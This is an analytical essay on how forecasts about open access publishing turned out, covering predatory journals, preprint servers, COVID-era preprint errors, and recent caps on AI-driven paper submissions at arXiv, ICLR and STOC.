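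By the time he wrote up the results, 157 journals had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it, and the other 49 had either gone dormant or not decided. Journals therefore accepted 52% of all submissions, or 62% of those they decided on. Only 36 submissions drew comments that recognized any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. Among journals that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the directory. Beall's list thus identified careless journals much better than chance, but nearly one in five of its journals that reached a decision rejected the paper, as it should have. The directory was supposed to help authors find sound journals, but it did little to protect them from careless ones.

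Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so his test can't show that fees caused the failures. Subscription publishers also published nonsense, and in 2014 Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 computer-generated papers from conference proceedings that they mostly sold by subscription. The test also measured only whether a journal would catch one obvious fake from an unknown author. Two Hindawi journals passed it, years before paper mills got thousands of papers into the company's special issues.

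The most cited estimate of the scale of predatory publishing comes from a 2015 study by Cenyu Shen and Bo-Christer Björk. They counted articles in a sample of 613 of the nearly 12,000 journals run by publishers on Beall's list. They estimated that output rose about 68% a year, from 53,000 articles in 2010 to 420,000 in 2014, in roughly 8,000 active journals. The average fee was $178 per article, so the journals took in about $75 million in 2014, far less than established publishers collect in fees.

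Walt Crawford, a library writer who went through the listed journals one by one, reached a much lower total for 2014. A few journals publish a large share of the articles, so a sample with slightly too many of them can produce a large overestimate. Both counts also depend on Beall's judgment, because they treat every article in a listed journal as predatory, even if it received proper review. The rapid growth is safe to accept, but the figure of 420,000 is probably too high.

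These journals were not as harmless as Shieber expected. Björk and two colleagues later followed 250 articles that such journals had published in 2014. More than half had no citations after five years, compared with 9% of articles in Scopus-indexed journals, so most of the papers did not mislead many researchers. But David Moher and colleagues examined 1,907 biomedical papers in suspected predatory journals and found that the studies had used data from more than two million people and over 8,000 animals. Patients had taken part in research that few people would ever find, and the good studies were largely lost to other researchers.

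### Why authors paid

Shen and Björk found that about three quarters of the authors were in Asia and Africa, and many commentators assumed these researchers were naive. Some were certainly deceived by journals that hid their fees until after acceptance or listed well-known academics as editors without asking them. But many authors had good reason to pay even if they knew what they were getting.

South Africa's government pays universities a subsidy for each article in an approved journal, about 100,000 rand ($7,500) in the mid-2010s. Some universities pass part of it on to the author. Johann Mouton and Astrid Valentine counted 4,246 South African papers from 2005 to 2014 in 48 journals that they judged probably or possibly predatory. At a typical fee of $178, an author who received even a tenth of the subsidy would have made more than $500 after the fee.

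The incentive also worked in richer countries. Derek Pyne studied the business school at his own small Canadian university and found that most of the faculty with research duties had published in predatory journals. Those papers were associated with higher pay and internal research awards. In India, a 2010 rule awarded points toward promotion for each publication. In the comments on a 2012 article in The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog, a research administrator in Malaysia described struggling to stop colleagues from playing a "number game". He expected the supply of predatory journals to continue as long as promotion depended on the number of papers.

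China's publication bonuses show how the details of a rule affect which journals benefit. Chinese universities paid some of the largest cash bonuses in the world, averaging nearly $44,000 in 2016 for a paper in *Nature* or *Science*, according to Wei Quan and colleagues. But they generally paid only for papers in journals listed by Web of Science, which left out most of Beall's list. The bonuses therefore helped indexed journals with easy standards, and the paper mills that targeted them, more than journals with no standing. In February 2020 two Chinese ministries told universities to stop paying per paper and to rely less on publication counts. The large Chinese share of papers in *Frontiers in Oncology* two years later suggests that the demand for publications outlasted the bonuses.

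### Lists, lawsuits and their side effects

The Directory of Open Access Journals raised its standards in 2014 and told every journal to apply again. In May 2016 it removed about 3,300 journals that had not submitted a valid application. These included some bad journals, but also small, honest ones whose volunteer editors had never completed the form.

Beall's list had a different weakness. One person decided what belonged on it, and Crawford found that Beall gave no stated reason for including 87% of the publishers. MDPI was added in 2014 and removed on appeal in 2015, which shows how poorly a yes-or-no listing suits a company with hundreds of journals of varying quality. In the Scholarly Kitchen discussion, one reader predicted that honest new publishers who could not get off the list would lose their respectable authors, turn to authors who wanted no review, and become "forced predators".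 Nobody seems to have tested this systematically. One possible example is Ashdin, a publisher on the list whose founder is the subject of Poynder's *The OA Interviews Ashry Aly of Ashdin* (2013). Ashdin is now a brand of OMICS, perhaps the most notorious predatory publisher of all, but a single case proves little.

Beall took the list down in January 2017. He later blamed pressure from his university, which said the decision was his own. Anonymous volunteers posted copies, and the company Cabells began selling its own list, which is now the most carefully maintained.

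Lists of approved journals can fail as well. In 2017, India's University Grants Commission drew up a list to decide which papers would count toward promotion, and let universities nominate journals. This gave publishers of sham journals a strong incentive to get them listed. When Bhushan Patwardhan and colleagues checked 1,009 of the nominated journals, only about one in nine met basic standards. The commission removed more than 4,000 journals in 2018, then started again with a stricter list, which it abandoned in 2025.

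Software may make such lists cheaper to compile, but it is not yet reliable enough to use alone. In 2025 Han Zhuang, Lizhen Liang and Daniel Acuna trained a program on journals that the open access directory had accepted or removed, then applied it to about 15,200 others. It flagged more than 1,400, but they estimated that around 350 of those were legitimate. If a university refused to count papers in any of the flagged journals, it would wrongly exclude about a quarter of them. Publishers may also avoid being flagged by fixing a suspicious website, which is cheaper than organizing real peer review.

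The strongest legal response was the US Federal Trade Commission's case against OMICS, a company in Hyderabad that claimed over 700 journals by 2015. In 2011 OMICS had invited Harnad, a cognitive scientist, to contribute to a proteomics journal and promised reviews within 21 days. The commission sued in 2016, accusing OMICS of deceiving researchers about peer review, editors and fees, and in 2019 a federal judge ordered OMICS to pay $50.1 million. By then the company had adapted by buying two Canadian publishers, which gave it established, reputable journals, and it remains in business. Poynder had warned in 2008, when Eysenbach was thinking about suing Bentham, that a ruling would be hard to enforce in another country.

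### How much credit the skeptics deserve

Elsevier's evidence to the committee predicted only half of the mechanism behind predatory journals. Elsevier was right that payment per article rewards a publisher for accepting bad papers, but its argument about pressure to increase output did not cover the large group of authors who would pay for a line on a résumé, even in a journal that nobody respected. Poynder was therefore too generous when he wrote in 2011 that Elsevier had predicted all this, even if out of self-interest. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive and critic of open access, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen in 2012 that anyone could infer such abuses from the author-pays model, but very few skeptics had done so in 2004.

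The committee foresaw predatory journals. It was not clearly on the skeptics' side, since it wanted public money for experiments with author fees. Esposito, a skeptic, foresaw the eager authors and the upstart companies but not the fraud. Shieber, an advocate, most accurately predicted how far the journals would spread, but they already existed when he wrote, and he was wrong about the harm.

The two predictions also imply different remedies. The submission fees that the committee recommended might have restrained an established publisher, but a company that never intended to review anything could have collected them too. The people who could have hurt that company's business were the university administrators and officials who decided what counted toward a promotion or a subsidy.

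## What did preprints change, and what did they leave as it was?

Preprint servers charge authors nothing and don't provide peer review, so nobody earns more by letting a bad paper through, but little prevents it either. Most predictions about preprints therefore concerned readers and rival journals. Advocates expected research to move faster and some journals to gradually disappear. Skeptics expected harm to patients, theft of ideas by competitors and cancelled library subscriptions.

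### Predictions from the 1990s

The success of arXiv among physicists convinced several people that journals would not last in their existing form. In 1994 Harnad proposed that all researchers put their papers in free public archives. If they did, he expected publishing to move from paper to the internet almost at once, at less than a quarter of the cost per page, and new publishers to replace those that refused to adapt. At about the same time Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at Bell Labs, predicted in his essay *Tragic Loss or Good Riddance?* that traditional scholarly journals would probably disappear within 10 to 20 years.

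Harold Varmus, then director of the NIH and later a founder of PLOS, proposed a free online archive for medicine in *E-BIOMED* (1999). Authors could submit a paper to an editorial board for the usual review, or have it posted almost immediately once two people with suitable credentials, such as a research grant, agreed that it was legitimate. Varmus thought authors would hesitate to skip review at first, but that many would come to do so because it was simple and quick.

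Critics asked whether the archive would fill up with "valueless or erroneous information". In a June addendum, Varmus replied that few scientists would knowingly post such material, because it would damage their reputations, and that physicists had seen little of it on arXiv. He called fears for patients "misplaced" because journals would still review the findings most likely to affect care, and clear labels would mark everything else. He accepted that the archive might exclude some fields until it had been tested.

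Arnold Relman, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, made the opposite forecast in that journal. Eysenbach (1999), in *Challenges and changing roles for medical journals in the cyberspace age*, quotes him as calling immediate publication of unreviewed clinical studies "risky" and predicting "probably disastrous effects" on journals. Relman thought a flourishing archive would very likely take enough submissions and income from most clinical journals to threaten their survival. Hoey, who edited the Canadian Medical Association's journal, was less worried. He thought editors and publishers could settle the problems by discussing them, and suggested that journals might make their electronic edition the official one so that they could post papers as soon as they accepted them. BioCentury's *Off-label opportunity in electronic journals* (1999) suggested that biotech companies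 might adapt too, by using the archive to reach doctors without going through journals or regulators.

Publishers feared free copies of reviewed papers more than they feared preprints. *Varmus Champions Free Cyberspace Access to All Biomedical Research Reports* (Pollner, 1999) describes a panel at which the head of an immunologists' society warned that journals would "go under". Yet she and the US president of *Nature* both said they could accept the unreviewed part of Varmus's plan. Varmus told them that journals would keep their identity and hierarchy.

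The skeptics largely won. In *PUBMED CENTRAL*, Harnad (1999) forwarded Varmus's August 30 announcement that the NIH would instead build a repository with that name. The NIH's list of press coverage, *E-biomed*, includes a *Science* headline about the change, "Focus Shifts to Reviewed Papers". Relman's warning about patients was partly self-defeating, in Merton's sense, because it helped stop the experiment that could have tested it. Medicine went without a large preprint server for another twenty years.

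### The journals survived

Physics provided an early test of whether free copies would end journal subscriptions. In 2005 Alma Swan and Sheridan Brown asked the American Physical Society and Institute of Physics Publishing how many subscriptions they had lost in arXiv's first 14 years, and neither could identify any. Physicists read new work on arXiv but still sent their own papers to journals, because the people who hired them wanted to see where their work had been published.

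Harnad's forecast had become more careful by then. In a March 2002 interview, he said that free copies might or might not reduce subscription income, and that "no one knows yet for sure". If they did, publishers would have to shrink into providers of peer review, or their editors would leave for publishers that had done so. Free copies never reduced subscription income on a large scale, so we can't judge the rest of the forecast. The physics evidence also covers only one group of fields. Several large publishers kept their embargoes when the NIH made deposit compulsory, so they clearly still expect free copies to cost them money.

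Odlyzko's deadline passed in 2014 or 2015. He was mostly right about paper, since few researchers by then read new articles in print. But the journals had moved online and kept their names, editors and prices, so Varmus better predicted what would last.

Journals did give up one of their defenses, the refusal to consider papers already posted online. This refusal came from the Ingelfinger rule, named after the *New England Journal* editor who announced it in 1969, under which a journal rejected any paper that had already appeared elsewhere. In 1999, as Eysenbach reported, both *Science* and the *New England Journal* counted posting a manuscript on the web as prior publication, so an author who posted one to get comments from colleagues risked being unable to publish in either. Eysenbach predicted that journals could not publish news before it appeared on the internet, and he was right. Both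 journals now consider papers posted as preprints. He also expected a new kind of journal that would evaluate papers already on the web instead of publishing its own. A few exist, and in 2023 eLife stopped accepting or rejecting the papers it reviews and began publishing assessments of them. It lost its impact factor as a result, which may explain why so few journals have followed.

Advocates were far too optimistic about timing. Varmus hoped to start within a year or two. The *BMJ* opened a server for clinical preprints in 1999, but it attracted fewer than 100 papers before closing in 2008. Biologists had no successful server until bioRxiv opened in November 2013, and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, followed in June 2019. bioRxiv grew quickly. Richard Abdill and Ran Blekhman counted 37,648 preprints in its first five years, including more than 2,100 in October 2018 alone. Two thirds of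 those posted before 2017 had later appeared in a journal. For most authors, then, a preprint was an earlier version of a journal article, and how much the work counted toward their careers still depended on the journal.

As predicted, preprints sped up science, at least for readers. A preprint appears within days, while a journal such as PLOS ONE may take more than half a year to accept a paper. In June 2020 the RECOVERY trial in Britain found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among severely ill COVID-19 patients. The team posted the full results as a preprint on June 22, and the *New England Journal* published them on July 17, a difference of 25 days that matters a great deal during a pandemic. But nobody has shown that reading a typical cell biology paper half a year earlier leads to discoveries that much sooner.

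Fears of stolen ideas are harder to check. A preprint gives its author a public date, which helps in disputes over who came first, and some journals promise not to reject a paper because a rival published after the preprint appeared. A manuscript under confidential review has no such protection, even though its reviewers may well be competitors. These are good reasons to think preprints reduce theft rather than increase it, but they are not a count of actual thefts.

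### Unreviewed medicine in a pandemic

By 2018 biologists were posting enough preprints that people again asked whether preprints could harm the public. In *Preprints Could Promote Confusion and Distortion*, Sheldon (2018), whom the site preLights identified as a senior press manager at the Science Media Centre, asked readers to imagine early findings suggesting that "a common vaccine is unsafe". He warned that such a preprint could go viral and mislead millions, whatever its authors intended. He also described the reverse problem, in which one reporter breaks a story from a preprint and everyone else ignores it as old news. As EASE's *Preprints* (2018), a summary for science editors, put it, weak work might get too much attention and better work too little. Contributors to preLights, who select and discuss preprints, answered that early sharing speeds up science and could improve public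 understanding.

Sheldon's example came true almost exactly. In September 2021 researchers in Ottawa posted a preprint on medRxiv reporting heart inflammation after about one in 1,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. They had divided 32 cases by 32,379 doses, but the real number of doses was about 855,000, which makes the rate roughly one in 27,000. Opponents of vaccination spread the paper widely before the researchers withdrew it, within about two weeks. Sheldon had identified the kind of claim and the reason nobody would stop it, though he wrote about journalists rushing to be first with a story, not vaccine opponents. He gave no date or frequency, so we can't judge from one case whether he was right about the scale.

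Researchers have assessed how reliable preprints are in general by comparing them with their published versions. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) examined 184 preprints from bioRxiv or medRxiv that journals had published by the end of April 2020. Four people compared the abstracts and graded every change in meaning. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the papers about COVID-19 (15 of 87) and 7.2% of the others (7 of 97). The published version contradicted the preprint in only one of the 184. In more than three quarters of the papers, the figures and tables were unchanged or only rearranged.

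These results are reassuring about the papers in the sample, but the sample leaves out the most worrying preprints, those too poor for any journal to accept. Only 4.0% of COVID-19 preprints and 3.0% of others had been published in a journal by the cutoff, so Brierley and colleagues studied only those published fastest. Small changes may also mean that hurried reviewers missed errors.

Studies of treatments, which matter most to Relman's forecast, changed more often. Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, found 139 studies with more than one version. The abstract's conclusion changed in 24% of them. The results changed importantly in 21%, meaning that the estimated effect moved by at least a tenth or gained or lost statistical significance.

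The worst known case involved ivermectin, a drug used against parasites. In November 2020 an Egyptian team posted a trial on the preprint server Research Square that appeared to show a drop of about 90% in COVID-19 deaths. Readers had viewed it more than 150,000 times by July 2021, when Research Square withdrew it. Jack Lawrence, a student in London, had found copied text and numbers that did not match the team's own data, and other investigators had found patient records that seemed to be duplicated. By then the trial had been included in several meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of many trials. In one, Andrew Hill and colleagues had reported 56% fewer deaths among patients who took ivermectin. After excluding trials with signs of fraud or a high risk of bias, they found no clear benefit.

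Relman's remedy, peer review, did not work either. The meta-analyses appeared in peer-reviewed journals, whose reviewers accepted the published totals without asking for the patient records. In May 2020 *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal* had each published a study based on hospital data from the company Surgisphere, and both journals retracted them within weeks because nobody could verify that the data were real. The *Lancet* paper led the World Health Organization to pause part of a trial. Unreviewed research did cause harm during the pandemic, as Relman predicted, but peer-reviewed papers caused some of the same harm because nobody had checked their data either, so preprints made less difference than the ivermectin story suggests.

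Varmus was only partly right to trust labels. The servers marked preprints as unreviewed, but Alice Fleerackers and colleagues found that only a little over half of the news stories they examined about COVID-19 preprints from early 2020 indicated that the findings were preliminary.

Varmus's addendum proposed screening out only libelous, salacious or otherwise unsuitable material. The medRxiv staff also check for ethical approval and trial registration, and they turn away papers that could endanger the public if they were wrong. In 2020 bioRxiv stopped taking papers that proposed COVID-19 treatments based only on computer predictions. Nobody examines the underlying data, so these checks can't catch a wrong denominator or an invented patient.

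### When papers became cheap to write

Varmus relied on reputation to keep junk out of E-biomed. That was sensible in 1999, when even a poor paper took weeks or months to write and an author could put their name to only a few a year. The work of writing limited submissions, though nobody had designed it to. Critics worried about large quantities of worthless papers, but neither they nor Varmus seems to have considered what would happen if writing a paper no longer took so much work.

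Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers, so volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. Submissions grew about 10% a year from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then 40% a year to 40,363 in September 2026. At the old rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers that month, roughly 15,700 fewer than it did. The month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

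Not all of the excess is AI-written or bad. More people are doing research on AI, and many use AI tools to write up real work faster. The number of papers in arXiv's own AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while other categories roughly doubled, according to the Chinese technology writer 闻乐 (2026). According to the same article, the moderators complain about papers with little content and "salami" papers, in which authors slice one study into several.

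arXiv has responded by adding controls it previously lacked. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them. Since October 1, 2026, each person may submit at most two papers a month, in any field. Rejected papers count toward this limit, which Boboris calls a stopgap. A 2024 rule also allows only three active submissions at a time.

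Some of its side effects are easy to predict. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, and on October 2 the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) forecast that large collaborations would get around it by having different co-authors submit. A team of five can still post ten papers a month, while someone working alone can post two. Anyone who can see which account submitted each paper could check this forecast within a few months. The limit will probably also have the welcome effect of leading some authors to combine papers they would otherwise have split, since splitting a study into four now uses up two months' allowance.

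The cell biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, rather than on how much science people do. Jones (2026) reported in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that the debate has since spread to other research platforms. Avasthi's point has become harder to dismiss because AI-written papers can be very good. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems through GitHub, a code-sharing site. It withdrew three of them (0.4%) for errors within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). More errors may turn up, but that is a low rate for a first day of public scrutiny. Under arXiv's new limit, a single submitter would have needed 30 years to post all 722 manuscripts there.

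Conferences in computer science, which review papers much as journals do, have grown even faster than arXiv.

| Venue | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, all fields | 20,569 (September 2024) | 40,363 (September 2026) | 96% in two years |
| ICLR, machine learning | 20,000 (2026) | 60,000 (2027) | 200% |
| ITCS, theory | n/a | n/a | 66% |
| SODA, algorithms | n/a | n/a | 50% |
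| STOC, theory | about 800 (2026) | 1,665 (2027) | 108% |

ICLR's figure tripled even though its organizers had introduced limits for 2027. Each author may appear on at most 20 papers, and on only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. ICLR said that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no qualified author, and that about 40% of those came from people who had submitted several, so the one-paper limit would have affected at most 8% of submissions. The 20-paper limit would have affected fewer than 0.2% of authors. Limits this loose stop extreme cases but don't affect general growth. CVPR, a computer vision conference, has a similar pair of rules, with a cap of 25 papers per author.

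The ICLR organizers also publicly forecast a side effect of their own rule, which reformers rarely do. A newcomer with three papers can now submit only one, unless a qualified researcher joins the other two as a coauthor. The organizers acknowledged that this rewards established researchers for "gift authorships" on work they had no part in, and asked people to report offers. They identified who would respond to the incentive and how, but didn't estimate how often it would happen.

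### What overloaded reviewers might do

Two theoretical studies predict what might happen next. Jiang (2025), in *Tenure Under Pressure*, simulated 30,000 business school researchers who send papers to 100 journals over six years. If each researcher submits two papers a year, a journal receives about 600 submissions a year and can publish perhaps 50 to 120, so it accepts 8 to 20%. If AI doubles submissions and journals publish no more papers than before, those rates halve. In the simulation, the first researchers to use AI gain, but acceptance rates then fall for everyone, and junior staff suffer most because universities judge them against people who published when it was easier. The result depends on journals not expanding, which is plausible for elite business journals, but publishers that charge per paper have expanded whenever they could.

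*Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models the reviewers. Suppose agreeing to review takes a researcher 4 units of effort, submitting a convincing report gains them 10 units of standing with the editor, and reading the paper takes another 2 to 12 units of effort, depending on how conscientious they are. Without AI, researchers accept only if reading takes 6 units or less, and everyone who accepts reads the paper. Now suppose an AI report is half as convincing as a real one. Submitting it gains 5 units of standing for 4 units of effort, so even the least conscientious researcher benefits from accepting. Researchers who would need more than 5 units of effort to read the paper do better by submitting an AI report instead.

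Suppose the effort of reading a paper is spread evenly across the people invited to review it. Before the change, 40 of every 100 accepted, and all 40 read the paper. Afterwards, all 100 accept, but 30 read it. The editor loses only a quarter of the real reviews but can no longer tell which reviews are real. The change is also sudden. As long as an AI report is less than 40% as convincing as a real one, reviewers gain nothing by faking, so nobody does it.

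Hakobyan concludes that a journal should normally respond to a flood of polished papers by becoming more selective. Once many reviewers are faking their reports, it should instead try to detect the fakes and accept more papers. Stricter selection would then make authors spend more effort on polish without helping the editor find better work.

The model's conclusion depends on its assumption that an AI report is pure noise. This was a fair simplification for the tools of 2023, but it is a poor one for models that can prove major theorems and find errors in published proofs. If an AI report contains real information, a reviewer who submits one is doing something useful, and the case for accepting more papers weakens. No journal has yet tested the advice.

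### A live experiment: STOC 2027

STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, has changed more of its rules at once than the other conferences. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reasons and argues that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, an author may appear on at most five submissions. Reviewers can see authors' names, whereas the 2026 conference used double-blind review, according to STOC's *General Information*. The organizers post every submission publicly. Each paper needs a video of an author explaining it, and everyone, including reviewers, may use AI if they disclose it.

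The committee also forecast 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new policies. STOC's public list had 1,665 papers on November 3, the day after the deadline, which is 4% above the top of the range and about twice the roughly 800 submitted in each of the previous two years. By the standards of the open access debate, this was an excellent forecast of size, though it helped that the committee had recent figures from similar conferences and was looking only weeks ahead.

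We can't tell from the count whether the rules worked. Without them, submissions might have reached 2,500, or 1,700. STOC grew faster than SODA and ITCS, but their deadlines came earlier, and AI models improved in between. The total could also fall, because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treat any paper without a video by November 16 as withdrawn. The count also doesn't measure how many papers an AI wrote, or how good they are. We can, however, use the public list to test the five-paper limit. If many more authors have exactly five papers than we would expect from the numbers with three or four, the limit probably held them back. At least one author has five, but a single case could be a coincidence.

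arXiv's monthly limit has already conflicted with a STOC rule. STOC's original call for papers required authors to post each submission on arXiv before the deadline. Then arXiv introduced its limit, and a person who finished five papers in October could have posted only two that month. According to the STOC organizers' later explanation, they post the papers themselves. They gave no reason for the change, but when two groups restrict the same authors without consulting each other, the combined rules can easily be ones that neither group wants.

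The most probable side effect of the STOC rules is that well-known authors will do better. In a 2017 experiment, Andrew Tomkins and colleagues had the same conference papers judged by reviewers who could see the authors' names and by others who could not. Reviewers who saw the names had about 60% higher odds of recommending papers by famous authors, and they showed a similar preference for papers from top universities. The effect may be stronger at STOC, because reviewers who suspect that a paper is machine-made will look to the author's name for reassurance. The conference announces its decisions on February 1, 2027, and anyone will then be able to compare acceptance rates for newcomers and regulars, but without a public list of papers rejected in 2026, it will be hard to tell how much of any gap is new.

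Reviewers will probably use the videos as a shortcut. They don't have to watch any, and watching all 1,665, at 20 to 30 minutes each, would take between 555 and 830 hours. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. With three reviews per paper, the 99 committee members would each need to supply or delegate about 50 reviews, so they will be tempted to do this. Researchers who are nervous on camera or less fluent in English will lose most. The videos should also become less informative over time. Authors must give the talks themselves, but they may use AI to organize them and prepare the slides, and they can learn to present a proof convincingly for 25 minutes without being able to answer a question about it. A short live interview would be harder to prepare for, but it would take much more work to run.

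ICLR's rule for newcomers gives teams a reason to add an established name, whereas STOC's five-paper limit should lead some established researchers to take their names off papers. A professor who has contributed to seven papers must leave their name off two or send two elsewhere. Most will probably choose another conference, so some of the papers STOC keeps out will add to reviewers' work at the next theory conference.

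Public posting may also revive the fear of stolen ideas. In 1999, a rival who read a preprint still needed months to build on it. Now, three months before STOC announces its decisions, a competitor can give an AI model all 1,665 papers and ask which results it can improve. The public posting date will prove that the original result came first, but some researchers may find a stronger version of their theorem online by the time their reviews arrive.

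## Why did each side see some side effects and miss others?

Here are fifteen predictions about open access from 1999 to 2004, each judged on five points. The first six came from people who published or had edited subscription journals, the next six from advocates, and the last three from a regulator and a parliamentary committee. "Party" means the people or firms that responded to the change. A dash means the forecaster said nothing on the point, and a question mark means the prediction is still untested on that point.

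| Prediction | Who and when | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed clinical studies will endanger patients and most clinical journals | Relman, 1999 | partly | no | – | partly | partly |
| Britain will pay 30 to 50% more | Elsevier, 2004 | yes | ? | – | partly | partly |
| Fees will have to rise far above $1,500 to cover costs | Elsevier, 2004 | yes | no | – | no | yes |
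| Publishers paid per article will reject fewer papers and print weaker ones | Elsevier, 2004 | partly | – | – | partly | partly |
| Top journals will have to take weaker papers or favor rich authors | Large publishers, 2004 | ? | ? | – | ? | ? |
| Authors without grants will struggle to pay | Royal Society, 2004 | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| Labels and reputation will keep unreviewed papers from doing harm | Varmus, 1999 | partly | – | – | partly | partly |
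| Other journals will take "a long, long wait" to convert | Harnad, 2003 | yes | – | yes | partly | yes |
| A deposit rule will push the remaining journals to allow free copies | Harnad, 2004 | partly | – | – | partly | partly |
| A paper will cost about 30% less to publish with author fees | Wellcome Trust, 2004 | yes | yes | – | partly | no |
| Authors will compare prices, which will hold fees down | Velterop, 2004 | no | – | – | no | no |
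| Fraud will barely change but will be easier to detect | Velterop, 2004 | partly | – | – | partly | no |
| Electronic publishing and free access will bring the journal market under control | Office of Fair Trading, 2002 | no | – | – | no | no |
| Author fees will be "extremely advantageous" to researchers in developing countries | Commons committee, 2004 | partly | – | – | no | partly |
| A fast, low-quality tier will sell to academics who just need publications | Commons committee, 2004 | yes | – | – | yes | yes |

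### Direction was easier than size or timing

Excluding the untested warning about top journals, six predictions were right about direction, six were partly right and two were wrong. Only five included any indication of size, and of those only Wellcome's is known to be right. Only Harnad's mentions time, and it gives "a long, long wait" rather than a date.

Wellcome's success is less impressive than it looks as a forecast of behavior, because its consultants priced work that publishers were already doing in 2004, such as managing peer review. They did not have to predict how anyone would respond to a new incentive, and none of the forecasters who did have to predict this produced a correct number.

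Warnings also did better than hopeful forecasts. All seven warnings tested so far came at least partly true, while only one of the seven hopeful forecasts was fully right and two were wrong. This is partly because warnings often require less to happen. Elsevier's warning would come true if just a few of the world's 2,000 or so publishers lowered their standards, whereas Velterop's forecast required authors across the market to compare prices.

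### What interests explain

Each side looked for problems in the model that threatened it. All six predictions from the subscription side are about harm or higher fees. Five of the advocates' six predictions are reassuring. The exception, Harnad's prediction of a long wait, is about a route that competed with the self-archiving he preferred.

The forecasters' interests are less useful for explaining who got the direction of the effects right, but they seem to have distorted the numbers. The typical fee in a gold journal in 2025 was about $1,700 in 2004 dollars. Elsevier's figure of $3,750 per article was more than double that, while the Budapest FAQ's $200 to $500 for the main expense was less than a third of it. Wellcome's consultants came much closer, with $1,950. They had no journals to sell, although their client favored open access.

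Interests also affected who listened. When Elsevier published its evidence, Suber (2004), in *More written testimony for UK inquiry*, listed claims from it, including that open access journals did peer review badly or not at all, and added "same old, same old". He was at a conference and had no time for a full reply. But Elsevier's more important point was about what payment per article would encourage publishers to do later, which someone expecting self-serving complaints could easily miss.

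Neutral forecasters were not always accurate. The Office of Fair Trading sold no journals, yet its forecast on prices was as bad as Velterop's. The Commons committee, which also had no stake, did much better at forecasting low-quality journals after a seven-month inquiry in which both sides testified. Hearing opposing sides argue may have helped more than neutrality did, though two bodies are too few to prove it.

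### The companies that switched sides

Interests can't explain the largest omission, the failure to foresee that subscription publishers would adopt author fees themselves. Elsevier knew more about its own options than anyone, yet its calculations compare a system funded by subscriptions with one funded by author fees, and its warnings about quality concern "Open Access publishers", as if these would remain separate companies from the subscription publishers.

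Yet *Elsevier's comments on evolutions in scientific, technical and medical publishing* includes most of what a reader would need to predict the change. It describes journals such as *Florida Entomologist*, where authors could pay to make a single paper free. It also suggests that open access publishers might have to add subscriptions, and in it Elsevier promises that it "will adapt and invest accordingly" if open access proves its worth. Elsevier thus described the hybrid model but expected open access publishers to adopt it. Instead, subscription publishers did so by adding author fees on a huge scale.

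Velterop also came close. He reported that many subscription journals were already trying or considering a mixed model, and he urged publishers to make the transition. He saw this only as progress and did not ask what publishers would charge once they could collect from both authors and readers.

Springer Nature's *2025 Open Access Report* puts the open access share of its primary research at 53%, or more than 288,000 articles. Subscription publishers have moved furthest toward open access where someone pays them to. The *Hybrid Open Access Dashboard* covers 13,019 hybrid journals in transformative agreements. In 2024, 19% of their articles worldwide were open access, compared with 56% of those by lead authors in Germany, where universities have national agreements with the largest publishers.

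A forecast is much easier to make if it assumes that other people won't change their strategies. Elsevier could estimate Britain's bill from two percentages because it assumed that every journal would charge authors and none would charge readers. If publishers can choose their own mix of author and reader charges, the bill depends on contracts that nobody has written yet. Harnad made the same simplification when he assumed that publishers would keep allowing free copies after a law required them.

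### Fees and career rules together

Some of the effects people missed needed two causes. Predatory journals, for example, depended on both author fees and employers who counted papers. A forecaster who considered only one of these would probably have missed them.

Velterop, a witness in 2004, complained about impact factors and about the Research Assessment Exercise, which graded British departments for funding. He treated the exercise as an obstacle to new journals and suggested that it consider favoring researchers who published in open access ones. Elsevier, another witness, noted that only two of about 500 open access journals had an impact rating, and thought it unclear how this would affect the exercise. It also suggested that institutions might press journals to accept papers "in the interests of self-promotion". Neither witness connected researchers' need to publish with the possibility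 of a journal that would accept any paper for a fee.

The format of the inquiry may partly explain why some side effects were missed. The committee asked about research assessment in its third question and about fraud in its fifth, and Velterop answered them separately. In his answer on fraud, he didn't mention what the assessment rules might tempt authors to buy.

The Royal Society correctly expected fees to be "based on the prestige of the journal", which contradicts Velterop's forecast of price competition. The society published prestigious journals itself, so it was well placed to know.

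The table only modestly supports this explanation. In its best forecast, the committee combined the fee with the need to publish, while most of the others considered the fee alone. But a second cause is easy to find afterwards. Picking the right combination beforehand is much harder, because even ten rules and habits that might matter make 45 possible pairs.

### Reasons to distrust the scores

These fifteen predictions are not a representative sample of what people expected. We know of them because a committee published its evidence or somebody archived a mailing list, and later writers tend to quote the ones that came true. Elsevier's warning about pressure to increase output is well known. In the same document, the company warned that online-only journals could reduce access, because only 11% of the world's population used the internet. That warning looks wrong now, so people have much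 less reason to repeat it.

The selection can also leave out good forecasts. Elsevier thought funders might try to save money by discouraging authors from publishing too often, which is close to the NIH's proposal to limit what each grant spends on publishing. If the table included Elsevier's forecast and the Royal Society's remark about prestige, the subscription side would score better.

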